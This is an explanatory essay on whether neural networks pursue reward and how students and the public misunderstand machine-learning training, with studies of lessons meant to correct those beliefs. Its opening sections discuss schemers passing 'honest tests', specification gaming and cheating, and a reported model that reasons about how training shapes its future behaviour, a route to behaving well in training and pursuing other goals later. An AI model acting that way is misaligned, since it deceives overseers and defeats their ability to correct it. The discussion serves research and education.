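Here r₀ is the reward that comes straight after the action, r₁ is the next one, and γ is a discount of at most 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, the first of two actions earns 1 and the second earns 2. The return is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 for the first action and 2 for the second. A network might come to pursue the return on its current action rather than the reward for the whole episode. Developers usually give a chatbot a single reward at the end of the episode. Without discounting, every action then has the same return, and nobody could tell from the chatbot's behaviour in training which of the two goals it had.

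Redwood Research suggests that the difference could matter for safety. A network that cares only about its current action has little reason to cooperate with its own later actions, and it could hardly seize power with a single action.

A network that wants influence over the model people will use is harder to detect. Developers could run an "honest test", truthfully offering the network full control of its reward inside an isolated system. A network that wants only immediate reward should accept, even if the developers then decline to release it. One that wants influence should refuse, because it would lose that influence by accepting. A schemer would also refuse, and a network that simply behaves well might too.

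These tests also require the network to believe the offer. If developers train it to refuse, it may learn only that the offers are not genuine, or training may replace a network that visibly seeks reward with one that secretly seeks influence.

### When reward-seeking might win

Whether reward-seeking spreads may depend on how varied the training tasks are. A toy mathematical model published in 2026 divides a network's attempts into those that use reasoning about reward and those that use task-specific skills. Reasoning about reward becomes more common if it scores better, but the task-specific skills improve at the same time.

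A simplified calculation shows how variety in the training tasks can matter. Suppose that a network reasons about reward in 1 per cent of its attempts, and that these attempts receive an average reward of 0.9, while the others receive 0.5. As in the two-action example, one logit represents the habit of reasoning about reward and another represents ordinary skill at the task. The learning rate is 1, and each step applies the average change. With one task, the habit's logit rises by only 0.004 in the first step, because the network so rarely reasons about reward, while the logit for ordinary skill rises by 0.25. After 13 steps, attempts that rely on ordinary skill also receive 0.9, and the network still reasons about reward in about 1 per cent of its attempts.

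Now suppose there are 100 tasks, each with its own skill, and one habit, reasoning about reward, that helps equally with all of them. Every task strengthens this habit, so its logit rises by 0.4 in the first step, faster than the logit of any skill. After six steps, the network reasons about reward in about 97 per cent of its attempts.

The contrast is this sharp because the calculation assumes that the habit transfers perfectly and the skills don't transfer at all. Real skills do transfer. Someone who learns arithmetic for one task can use it in many others without thinking about reward. Reasoning about reward may also be useless to a network that lacks the skill to act on its conclusions. In the published model, too, reward-seeking needs more varied tasks to win if it is rare at first, but the model's author cautions against taking the details seriously. Researchers would first have to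 measure how well each kind of reasoning transfers in real networks.

### Looking for motives in recent models

Developers now check their own models for behaviour that might reveal such motives. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, assesses the model for "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". All three terms describe behaviour rather than motive. A network that wanted reward would game its grading, but so would one with a narrow habit of passing tests by any means.

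Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that the model GLM-5.3 went further than thinking about its grader and occasionally reasoned about how training might change its own behaviour. Writing for the safety organisation Apollo Research, they were reviewing ordinary tests of the model's behaviour. They had not tried to provoke such reasoning, and the tests did not mention training. In some transcripts, the model reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account in deciding what to do.

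This suggests that a network can take training into account, contrary to what some might conclude from Ringer's story. GLM-5.3 didn't need to see a reward or remember an earlier attempt, because it could work out what training would probably do. But its reasoning does not show that it wanted reward. It seemed to care about how future models would behave, and to be protecting goals that it believed its developers shared. In that respect it resembles a schemer, though an apparently well-meaning one. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and pursue those goals afterwards. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking and elaborate reasoning about how tasks are set up, so the model may have wanted reward first and come to care about other things later.

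## What students and the public think machine learning training is

The dispute over reward is between people who know how training works. Most people don't, but many use chatbots anyway and have some idea of where the answers come from. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults about this, weighting the sample to represent the country. The institute's own analysis concentrated on attitudes to AI, but it published the full data. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed the answers to two questions about how chatbots work:

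| Question | Answer chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How do AI systems learn to write? | They read huge amounts of text | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote rules for how to write | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What does a chatbot do when someone asks it a question? | It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | It guesses which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
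| | It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| | A person in the background writes the answer | 6% |

Reading is the best answer to the first question and was the most popular, but 56 per cent chose one of the answers in which people had put the writing into the system directly. Those who chose typed-in answers were partly right, because developers refine a base model on examples of good answers, some of which people write.

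Respondents did worse on the second question. The 28 per cent who answered correctly were hardly more than the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, and the difference is within the survey's margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Two thirds of the adults thought that a chatbot's answer already existed, in a database or a script, before anyone asked the question. Using chatbots didn't seem to help, since 27 per cent of regular users chose the correct answer and 44 per cent chose the database. On the first question, however, frequent users, college graduates and the youngest adults did better, while older people tended to choose the programmers' rules.

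None of the survey's answers was that a chatbot learns because it wants or needs to improve, so the survey doesn't show how many people would give the equivalent of a need-based explanation.

### Six misconceptions from five interviews

An interviewer can find out what people think without giving them a list of answers. Marx, Witt and Leonhardt (2024), in *Identifying Secondary School Students' Misconceptions about Machine Learning*, interviewed five students about ChatGPT and facial recognition, and named six misconceptions. The descriptions below draw on Marx, Leonhardt and Bergner (2026), in *Impact of a Data-driven Teaching Approach on 9th Graders Conceptual Understanding*:

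- **Programmed behaviour:** developers decided in advance some or all of what the system does.
- **Storage:** the system keeps its training data and retrieves it, or compares new inputs with it.
- **Exactness:** the results are precise and never wrong.
- **Continuous learning:** the system goes on learning by itself while people use it.
- **User training:** the people who use the system train it.
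- **Autonomous data gathering:** the system searches for the data it needs and chooses among them.

Five students are too few to show how common these ideas are, and facial recognition may have encouraged two of the ideas. When someone sets up face unlocking, the phone stores a numerical description of that person's face and compares each new face with it. A student who says that the phone stores something, and that the user taught it, is therefore partly right. Students go wrong if they think the network that turns faces into numbers also keeps the photographs it was trained on.

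Chatbots are confusing because the product contains more than a trained network. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes three places where the product can hold information: the model's parameters, the text of the current conversation, and external stores such as saved notes or searchable documents. The parameters stay fixed while people use the model, but the product can still learn from a user by saving facts about them. The developer may also train a later model on records of conversations.

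Looking things up can't explain chatbot answers in general, because a chatbot can write a limerick about a moth made of pastry even if no database contains one. Models do sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word. A chatbot with a search tool also fetches documents, but the model still composes the answer from them a word or so at a time.

The clearest example of a need-based explanation comes from *Exploring Students' Preinstructional Mental Models of Machine Learning* (Marx, Leonhardt and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report by the same group of researchers who conducted the five interviews. One of its eight German students described AI as striving to improve itself and always learning. Another thought that developers had given ChatGPT grammatical rules and some vocabulary, and that it had then searched the internet on its own for more words. This answer combines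 an outside designer with a system that acts by itself, much as some biology students combine mutation with need. Most of the eight, however, assumed that AI compares its input with stored training data.

### What larger groups of students said

*Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence* (Mertala and Fagerlund, 2023) analysed written answers collected from 195 pupils aged 12 or 13 in spring 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Thirty-five pupils (18 per cent) described AI as something like a person, including one who called AI robots a "form of life". Twelve (6 per cent) thought of it as a machine with knowledge or intelligence already installed. Another ten thought the term referred to people's own thinking.

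Mertala and Fagerlund consider these misconceptions superficial because only 18 per cent of the pupils said that they knew the subject well. If so, they would be easier to correct than errors about evolution, which researchers such as Kelemen think come from a bias people never entirely lose. But the pupils' low opinion of their own knowledge is weak evidence for this, since a pupil who is unsure how AI works may still fall back on the same intuition every time the question comes up.

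*What Do Children Think About AI?*, by Kasinidou, Kleanthous and Otterbacher, reports a survey of 233 pupils aged 9 to 12 in Cyprus between November 2023 and April 2024. Asked to define AI, 50 mentioned robots and 29 digital devices, while 68 said they didn't know. Seven referred to AI as something that people develop, and five as something that works by itself. One child wrote that AI is "very smart but not smarter than a human because the human programmed it". This child believed that a human programs AI and drew a false conclusion from that, since chess programs have long beaten the people who wrote them.

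These two studies provide little evidence about how people understand training, because a child can define AI as a robot without having any view on how the robot acquired its abilities. But asking about training directly can suggest an answer. Mertala and Fagerlund criticise an earlier study that asked children how one could teach a computer, because the question implied that computers can be taught. The wording of the American survey's question about how AI systems "learn" to write similarly suggests that these systems learn.

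In *GenAI-101*, Rismanchian, Babar and Doroudi (2025) surveyed 568 undergraduates in the United States in March and May 2024, using 14 knowledge questions whose wrong options reflected known misunderstandings. A computer program then grouped students with similar answers. One group, containing 28 per cent of the students, combined two ideas that seem hard to reconcile. Its members typically chose the answers that a chatbot gets a multiplication wrong because it works step by step, as people do, and makes a mistake along the way, and that it writes code by searching a database for the best match.

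The 28 per cent figure is uncertain. One standard method suggested dividing the students into eight groups instead of three. A group's typical answers are also only its most common ones, so some members will have given few of them. The answer about multiplication has become harder to mark wrong too, because current chatbots often write out their working in steps. Still, the result suggests that people may think of a chatbot as a person or as a database depending on the question.

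Morales-Navarro and Kafai (2024), in *Investigating Youths’ Everyday Understanding of Machine Learning Applications*, go further and doubt that young people have settled theories of machine learning. Like Svoboda and colleagues on evolution, they argue that partial ideas can help students learn. In spring 2022 they ran a two-hour workshop where teenagers explained devices such as a voice assistant and a baseball cap that reacts to cheering. A boy called Jamar said the cap contained "a programmed example" of a crowd at one team's game. When another participant asked about other teams' games, Jamar reconsidered and said that AI finds a pattern in the examples, so it doesn't matter whose fans are cheering.

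A good question was enough to move Jamar from describing storage to describing something close to learning. The teenagers generally thought that people design such systems and supply examples for them to learn from, which is roughly right. But the study covers only 11 consenting participants, all from a science programme, and none of them explained how an example changes the system. One referred to "the neural network or whatever". They knew that training uses data but did not know that it consists of repeated small changes to parameters.

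### How these errors compare with errors about evolution

Some of these beliefs resemble the mistaken explanations of the brown beetles, and others have no close counterpart:

| Belief about a network | Nearest error about beetles | What is true in it |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers wrote its rules | An outside agent made them brown | Developers write the training program and choose the data and scoring |
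| It learns because it wants to improve | They turned brown because they needed to | Training does change the network in ways that lower its loss |
| It looks up stored answers | None | Some products search documents, and models repeat some training text |
| It keeps learning as people use it | Organs grow stronger with use | Products can save notes, and later training can use conversations |
| It finds its own data | Animals acquire traits by their own efforts | Developers' programs collect text from the web automatically |
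| It is always exact | None | Developers can set a model to give repeatable answers, though these may be wrong |

The closest resemblance is between the belief that programmers write a model's rules and the belief that an external designer produced an organism's traits. Both attribute a feature to an agent who wanted it and put it there, and leave out the process that produced it. The belief that a model looks up its answers is more like the schoolboy Bert's idea that trained dogs have puppies that already know how to retrieve, because both get a mechanism wrong and neither involves a purpose.

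Students who think a network keeps learning while people use it are mistaken only about when the change happens, since training does change an individual network. The corresponding belief about evolution is a different kind of mistake, because an animal's use of an organ doesn't change the species in the way Lamarck thought.

The errors also differ in how common they are. Students often explain evolution by need, but the clearest need-based explanation of machine learning in these studies came from one student in a set of eight interviews. People much more often describe AI as human-like, but someone may think that a finished chatbot reasons or has feelings without thinking that its wishes caused its abilities. Researchers have rarely asked people why training changes a network, though, so need-based explanations of machine learning may be more common than they seem.

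Similar errors about evolution and machine learning may also have different causes. Marx, Leonhardt and Bergner trace students' ideas about machine learning to a tendency to see AI as human and to habits of thought from ordinary computing. Conventional programs do follow rules that somebody wrote and retrieve stored records. A person who says the same about a chatbot is generalising from decades of accurate experience, whereas nobody has comparable experience of designed animals. The mistake about chatbots therefore doesn't require an intuition that things in the world exist for a purpose.

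The American survey fits this account, because older people, who have lived longest with conventional software, were more likely to choose the answer about programmers' rules. However, younger people may have heard more about AI. Among the American undergraduates, computer science students who weren't taking the AI course did not score significantly differently from students outside science and technology, after adjusting for factors such as how often they used chatbots. The computer science students might have scored lower if experience of ordinary programming were strongly misleading, but they had probably also learned more about AI, which could have offset this.

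### Developers really do have intentions

The two subjects differ mainly in that a design explanation is always wrong for a beetle's colour but can be partly right for a chatbot's behaviour. "Because Anthropic wanted it to be" is a reasonable short answer to why Claude is polite, even though no programmer wrote a rule for politeness.

The same kind of answer fails for GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI did not intend. Someone who thinks that programmers write a chatbot's rules would probably conclude that OpenAI had planned the flattery, and might wrongly expect an engineer to fix it by deleting the line of code responsible.

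In a more sophisticated version of the error, some people think of the later stages of training as a removable safety filter placed over a neutral model. Lin points out that this training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Products can also have separate filters, which developers can remove without retraining the model, but they can't remove the effects of training this way.

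A biology teacher can tell students that no one designed the beetle and stop there, but a teacher explaining chatbots has to help students work out whether the developers wanted each behaviour, and then how training or written instructions produced it.

### Do the same people make both kinds of error?

None of these studies had the same people explain both living things and the training of a network, so they can't show whether someone who thinks that beetles turned brown because they needed to is also more likely to misunderstand machine learning. Mertala and Fagerlund mention natural selection only as another example of an idea that people understand poorly even after studying it. The studies also didn't test this link among people who build AI systems, although Lin thinks that researchers can hold informal theories alongside their technical knowledge.

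If a general tendency to see design causes both errors, people who accept unwarranted claims about purpose in nature should also tend to say that programmers wrote a chatbot's rules. If the error about chatbots comes from experience with computers, it should depend more on what software people have used or written. A researcher would have to control for general scientific knowledge, because people who know a lot of science will probably do better on both subjects for that reason alone.

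Questions about chatbots would also need more care than the usual questions about animals. It is a mistake to agree that bats hunt mosquitoes to control overpopulation, but not to agree that a chatbot is polite because its developers wanted it to be. Cases like GPT-4o's flattery would work better, because training produced a result the developers didn't intend. People could say whether the model flattered users because OpenAI wanted it to, because the model wanted approval, because it had found flattering replies in a database, or because the scoring had favoured flattery.

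## Lessons that try to correct beliefs about training

Most introductory lessons on machine learning have students collect examples, train a model on them and check how well it works, without looking inside the model. This approach appears in 55 per cent of the teaching studies in a review that Marx and colleagues cite. It ought to correct the belief that a system finds its own data, because the students supply the data. It may do less to correct the belief that programmers wrote the system's rules, because students never see where else the rules could come from.

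### Three hours in an imaginary museum

Marx and colleagues tested such a lesson on 83 German ninth-graders who had never studied machine learning at school. In a three-hour workshop, the students built a model for a fictional museum app that recognises artworks. They used Teachable Machine, a website that trains an image classifier on webcam pictures. Working in pairs, they photographed 3D-printed figurines from several angles and swapped figurines with other pairs to get more varied pictures. They then tested their models on images with unfamiliar backgrounds, discussed what makes a good training picture, and retrained the models. At the end, the teacher showed them how a decision tree, a chain of simple questions, can be learned from data.

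Before and after the workshop, the students took the Concept Inventory on Machine Learning, which covers seven concepts. For each concept, it has one question about unlocking a phone by facial recognition and another about ChatGPT. The average score rose from 26.41 to 31.04 out of 51, a gain of 4.63 out of a possible 24.59 points. This fraction, 0.188, is called the normalised gain, and researchers usually consider anything below 0.3 low.

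The table gives the normalised gain for each question where scores changed significantly. A dash means no significant change.

| Concept | What students should understand | Facial recognition | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Developers can't check a model by reading its parameters, so they measure how well it works | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Phase separation | The model learns during training, not while people use it | 0.28 | 0.36 |
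| Data selection | Developers choose the data or decide what to collect | – | 0.52 |
| Data quality | More data doesn't help if the data are biased or wrong | – | – |
| Model generation | Training finds patterns in the data, and the finished model no longer needs the data | – | – |
| Implementation | Developers program the model's structure and training, but not its parameter values | – | – |
| Statistical models | The model's outputs are probabilities | – | – |

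Students improved on things they had done themselves, such as testing a model and then using it. Their beliefs about what happens inside a model hardly changed, and many still thought that it stores its training data and looks things up. The only learning mechanism the workshop showed was a decision tree, whose branching questions do not resemble a network's parameters.

Apart from two multiple-choice questions, students judged each statement true or false, so someone who guessed would have scored about 25, and the class began hardly above that. Each question also had only one true statement, so a student who rejected every statement would have scored about 37, well above the class average after the workshop. Some of the gain could come from students becoming more sceptical of any claim about AI, although that wouldn't easily explain why they improved on some concepts and not others. The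 study had no comparison group. Students took the second test straight after the workshop, so we don't know how long the gains lasted.

### Why fewer students accepted a correct answer

After the workshop, significantly fewer students agreed with the correct statement that a text model "generates text using rules it has learned itself". Marx and colleagues suggest that the workshop emphasized developers' decisions so much that students credited the system with less autonomy, in effect seeing it more as something people had programmed.

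If that is right, one might expect more students to have said that developers write a model's rules, but scores on the implementation questions didn't change significantly. The word "itself" may have caused some of the trouble. The workshop taught students, correctly, that a model doesn't collect data by itself or keep learning by itself. Some may have concluded that a model does nothing by itself, much as biology students can learn to reject any sentence containing "in order to".

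Either way, the students had learned who chooses the data but not what the training program does with it. Marx and colleagues conclude that lessons about developers' choices must also explain what the model learns on its own.

Another surprise was that students improved more on ChatGPT than on facial recognition, although they had spent the workshop training a model on images. Marx and colleagues take this as a sign that students' ideas depend on the context. Another reason may be that some of the wrong statements about facial recognition are partly true, since a phone does store a description of its owner's face.

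Students who began with more misconceptions did not learn significantly less. Initial misconceptions explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in learning. But this analysis counted only how many more correct statements students recognised, so it can't show whether they stopped believing incorrect ones. A student can accept that developers choose the data while still believing that the model stores that data.

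### Refuting the error in a text

In *Leveraging Conceptual Change regarding Artificial Intelligence in Computer Science Education*, Kreinsen, Rabe and colleagues (2024) tried a more direct method with 76 German students in the tenth and eleventh grades. One group read a "conceptual change text", similar to the refutation texts used in biology, and a control group did not. Those who read it agreed more with the idea it taught. According to Marx and colleagues, the improvement concerned the belief that developers program a model's behaviour, which their own workshop had failed to change.

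This is encouraging, but Kreinsen and colleagues say that the validity of their results needs critical discussion, and they reported no effect sizes, as Marx and colleagues note. Agreeing with an idea just after reading it is also easier than using it to explain a new case. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) warns that refutation texts often fail to produce lasting change, partly because they give all readers the same argument, regardless of why they believe the myth.

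### Matchboxes, marshmallows and paper fish

In a much older lesson, students carry out the training by hand. *Using Matchboxes to Teach the Basics of Machine Learning* (2022) traces it to the writer Martin Gardner, who in 1962 described a machine made of matchboxes that learns to play a board game. The best-known version plays Hexapawn, which has three pawns a side on a board of nine squares. Each matchbox stands for a position and contains beads, with a different colour for each possible move. On the machine's turn, a student draws a bead at random and makes that move. If the machine loses, the student removes the bead for its last move. Removing one bead from a box of three raises the chance of each remaining move from a third to a half.

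Students can see that nobody wrote the machine's strategy and that a box of beads doesn't want to win. But the beads are a varied population from which losing beads are removed, so the machine illustrates selection better than it illustrates gradient descent. In 2023, Andreas Mühling and Gregor Große-Bölting studied secondary students who had played Hexapawn and found only moderate changes in the students' ideas about machine learning. Marx and colleagues point out that the students had no tasks that made them reflect on the game. The students may have needed a teacher to explain what the beads stood for.

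In *Jumpy* (Vielsack, Landman and Kohn, 2026), students take the place of the AI. Pairs of 11- and 12-year-olds steer cups of hot chocolate around a video game, collecting marshmallows, and have to work out for themselves what raises the score. The researchers compared 38 children who played it with 64 who spent the session on programming or robotics. Familiarity with the terms "reward function", "agent" and "reinforcement learning" rose significantly more among the players than in the comparison group.

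The children rated their own familiarity with the terms, which doesn't show that they understood them. The game could also mislead children about reward. A child playing it sees the score, wants a higher one and plans how to get it, while a network in basic reinforcement learning never receives its reward as an input. Vielsack and colleagues intend teachers to discuss how the children's learning differs from an AI's, and this seems the most important difference to cover.

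In *Unplugged Activities on Machine Learning and Their Evaluation Through Mental States Attribution*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2026) taught their main lesson without a computer. At a book fair and a science fair in Italy, children aged 9 to 12 did ten short tasks in about an hour. They sorted cartoon fish into classes, chose photographs that would help a machine recognise dogs, and applied a rigid template for smiles that rejected some clearly smiling faces. Before and after the tasks, they answered 26 questions about an AI robot's mental states, such as whether it can understand.

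Among the 104 children who completed both questionnaires, the overall level of mental states they attributed to the AI didn't change significantly. It is hard to say whether this is a failure, because Baldoni and colleagues expected children who understood machine learning better to credit the AI with more ability to act and decide but less ability to feel, and those changes could cancel out. The questions are also about what a finished AI is like, so a child could think that the robot understands fish and still know that training on examples produced its behaviour.

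Teaching children ordinary programming doesn't seem to change their ideas about AI. Many of the same researchers had earlier tried a course based on block coding, described in *Does Any AI-Based Activity Contribute to Develop AI Conception?* (2024), and Marx and colleagues report that it produced no significant change.

### Watching a small model learn

The closest counterpart to Avida-ED is the Little Language Machine, which trains a small language model in a web browser. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) set it as homework for first-year computing students at a Finnish university. The students chose text, such as Shakespeare or children's stories, and watched the loss change as the model's output went from random characters to increasingly coherent writing.

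Before and after a lesson, 162 students explained why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. The share who blamed the training data rose from 13 to 38 per cent. Mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model had searched the web badly or mistranslated from English, fell from 37 to 10. The course had not yet covered machine learning, but the study had no control group.

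Students often wrote that the data set was too small or the training too short. That was true of the models on their laptops, but it is a poor explanation of why a chatbot trained on trillions of words makes mistakes. Like the biology students who learned about mutation from Avidians but didn't apply it to tobacco plants, they may have learned mainly about the example they studied. Explaining a model's failures is also different from explaining how it acquired its abilities, since a student could blame bad data for an error and still think the model looks up its correct answers.

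### A story and a confrontation

A picture book about gradient descent, modelled on the pilosa stories, is only a proposal. It could be about a machine that predicts how many centimetres a seedling will grow by multiplying the days of sunshine by the number on a dial. The seedlings grow 2 centimetres per day of sunshine, but the dial starts at 1. The first seedling gets three days of sun and grows 6 centimetres, while the machine predicts 3. The training program calculates that a higher number would have given a smaller error, and turns the dial up to 1.18. After a second seedling, with two days of sun, the dial is at about 1.25. (These steps use squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.01.) After many more seedlings, it is very close to 2.

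The children then throw away all the records and ask about a seedling with five days of sun, a case the records didn't include. The machine predicts 10 centimetres. Nobody typed in the 2, no record contained the answer, and the dial didn't want to be right. The story would also have to make clear that the same dial changes throughout, because children who know the pilosas might otherwise imagine many dials, with the best ones surviving.

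Confrontation works best with a case where the mistaken belief leads to a wrong prediction. Lane writes in *Teaching students that machine learning doesn’t always learn what we intend it to* that some of his best lessons came when a model did the "wrong" thing. GPT-4o's flattery could challenge the belief that developers program everything a chatbot does. To challenge the belief that networks want reward, a teacher could describe the network that learned to prefer action A, then ask what it will do once the programmer deletes the code that calculates rewards. Students who think it acts to get reward may expect it to stop, but its choices won't change.

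Kreinsen and colleagues tested a text that confronts mistaken beliefs, but the exercise about reward is another proposal. Day of AI's *How Do Machines Learn?* is a ready-made lesson that could include the exercise. Students build a game in the programming language Scratch and add a reinforcement learning agent, so they can compare the rules they wrote with the behaviour the agent learned.

### A fairer test

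Researchers could randomly assign students to one of three lessons of equal length. One group would take the data workshop, another would take a shorter version followed by the dial story and the prediction about reward, and the third would practise using chatbots. Comparing the first two groups would show whether explaining what happens inside a model helps. *Can Children Understand Machine Learning Concepts?* (Hitron, Orlev and colleagues, 2019) reports a related comparison using a system that recognises gestures. According to Marx and colleagues, only the children who had access to the whole process became much better at explaining how the system handled data.

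The study would need about 175 students in each of its three groups, or 525 altogether, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two of the groups. It would need more if researchers assigned whole classes instead of individual students.

The existing inventory could measure many of the students' beliefs, but the misconceptions behind its wrong answers don't include the belief that a network wants reward. New questions could describe an unfamiliar system. Suppose a small network controls a robot arm that packs boxes. In training, a program scored each attempt, but the network received only camera images and never the score. The arm now taps every box twice before lifting it, which nobody planned. Students would say how it came to do this:

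| Answer | Belief |
|---|---|
| A programmer wrote an instruction to tap twice | It was programmed to |
| The network wanted a higher score and realised that tapping would bring one | It wants reward |
| Attempts with tapping scored better, so training strengthened the parameters that led to tapping | Training produced the behaviour (correct) |

The correct answer follows Turner's account in *Reward is not the optimization target*. It avoids the language of selection, which one reader of Ringer's essay *Models don't get reward* warned can also be misleading.

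The arm has to be simple, because a capable chatbot might really want reward. It also helps to ask how the behaviour arose instead of what the network is doing now, because even if a network does want reward, something in its training must have produced that want.

Some questions should have a design explanation as the correct answer. For example, the same arm might stop whenever a person comes near because an engineer wrote a rule that cuts the power. Students who had only learned to reject any mention of programmers would get this question wrong. Using equal numbers of true and false statements would also prevent students from scoring well by rejecting everything.

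Students should also explain one case in their own words, and researchers should check whether the students connect an attempt to its score, the score to a change in the parameters, and that change to later behaviour. Many adults find it hard to connect steps like these. *Preservice teachers' mechanistic reasoning about machine learning and artificial intelligence* found that trainee teachers' first explanations of how a computer recognises drawings rarely linked the events that lead to a correct guess.

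A second test some months later would show whether the gains last, and the control group should take it at the same time. In *Almighty ChatGPT?*, a study of gifted secondary students, misconceptions about AI seemed to become less common between 2023 and 2024, but individual students' beliefs didn't change. A researcher who compared this year's taught class with last year's untaught one could therefore mistake an existing difference between the classes for an effect of the lesson.

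The students should also explain, before and after the lesson, why the beetles turned brown. A student who has just learned that training gradually improves a single network might find it easier to believe that each beetle gradually changes too.
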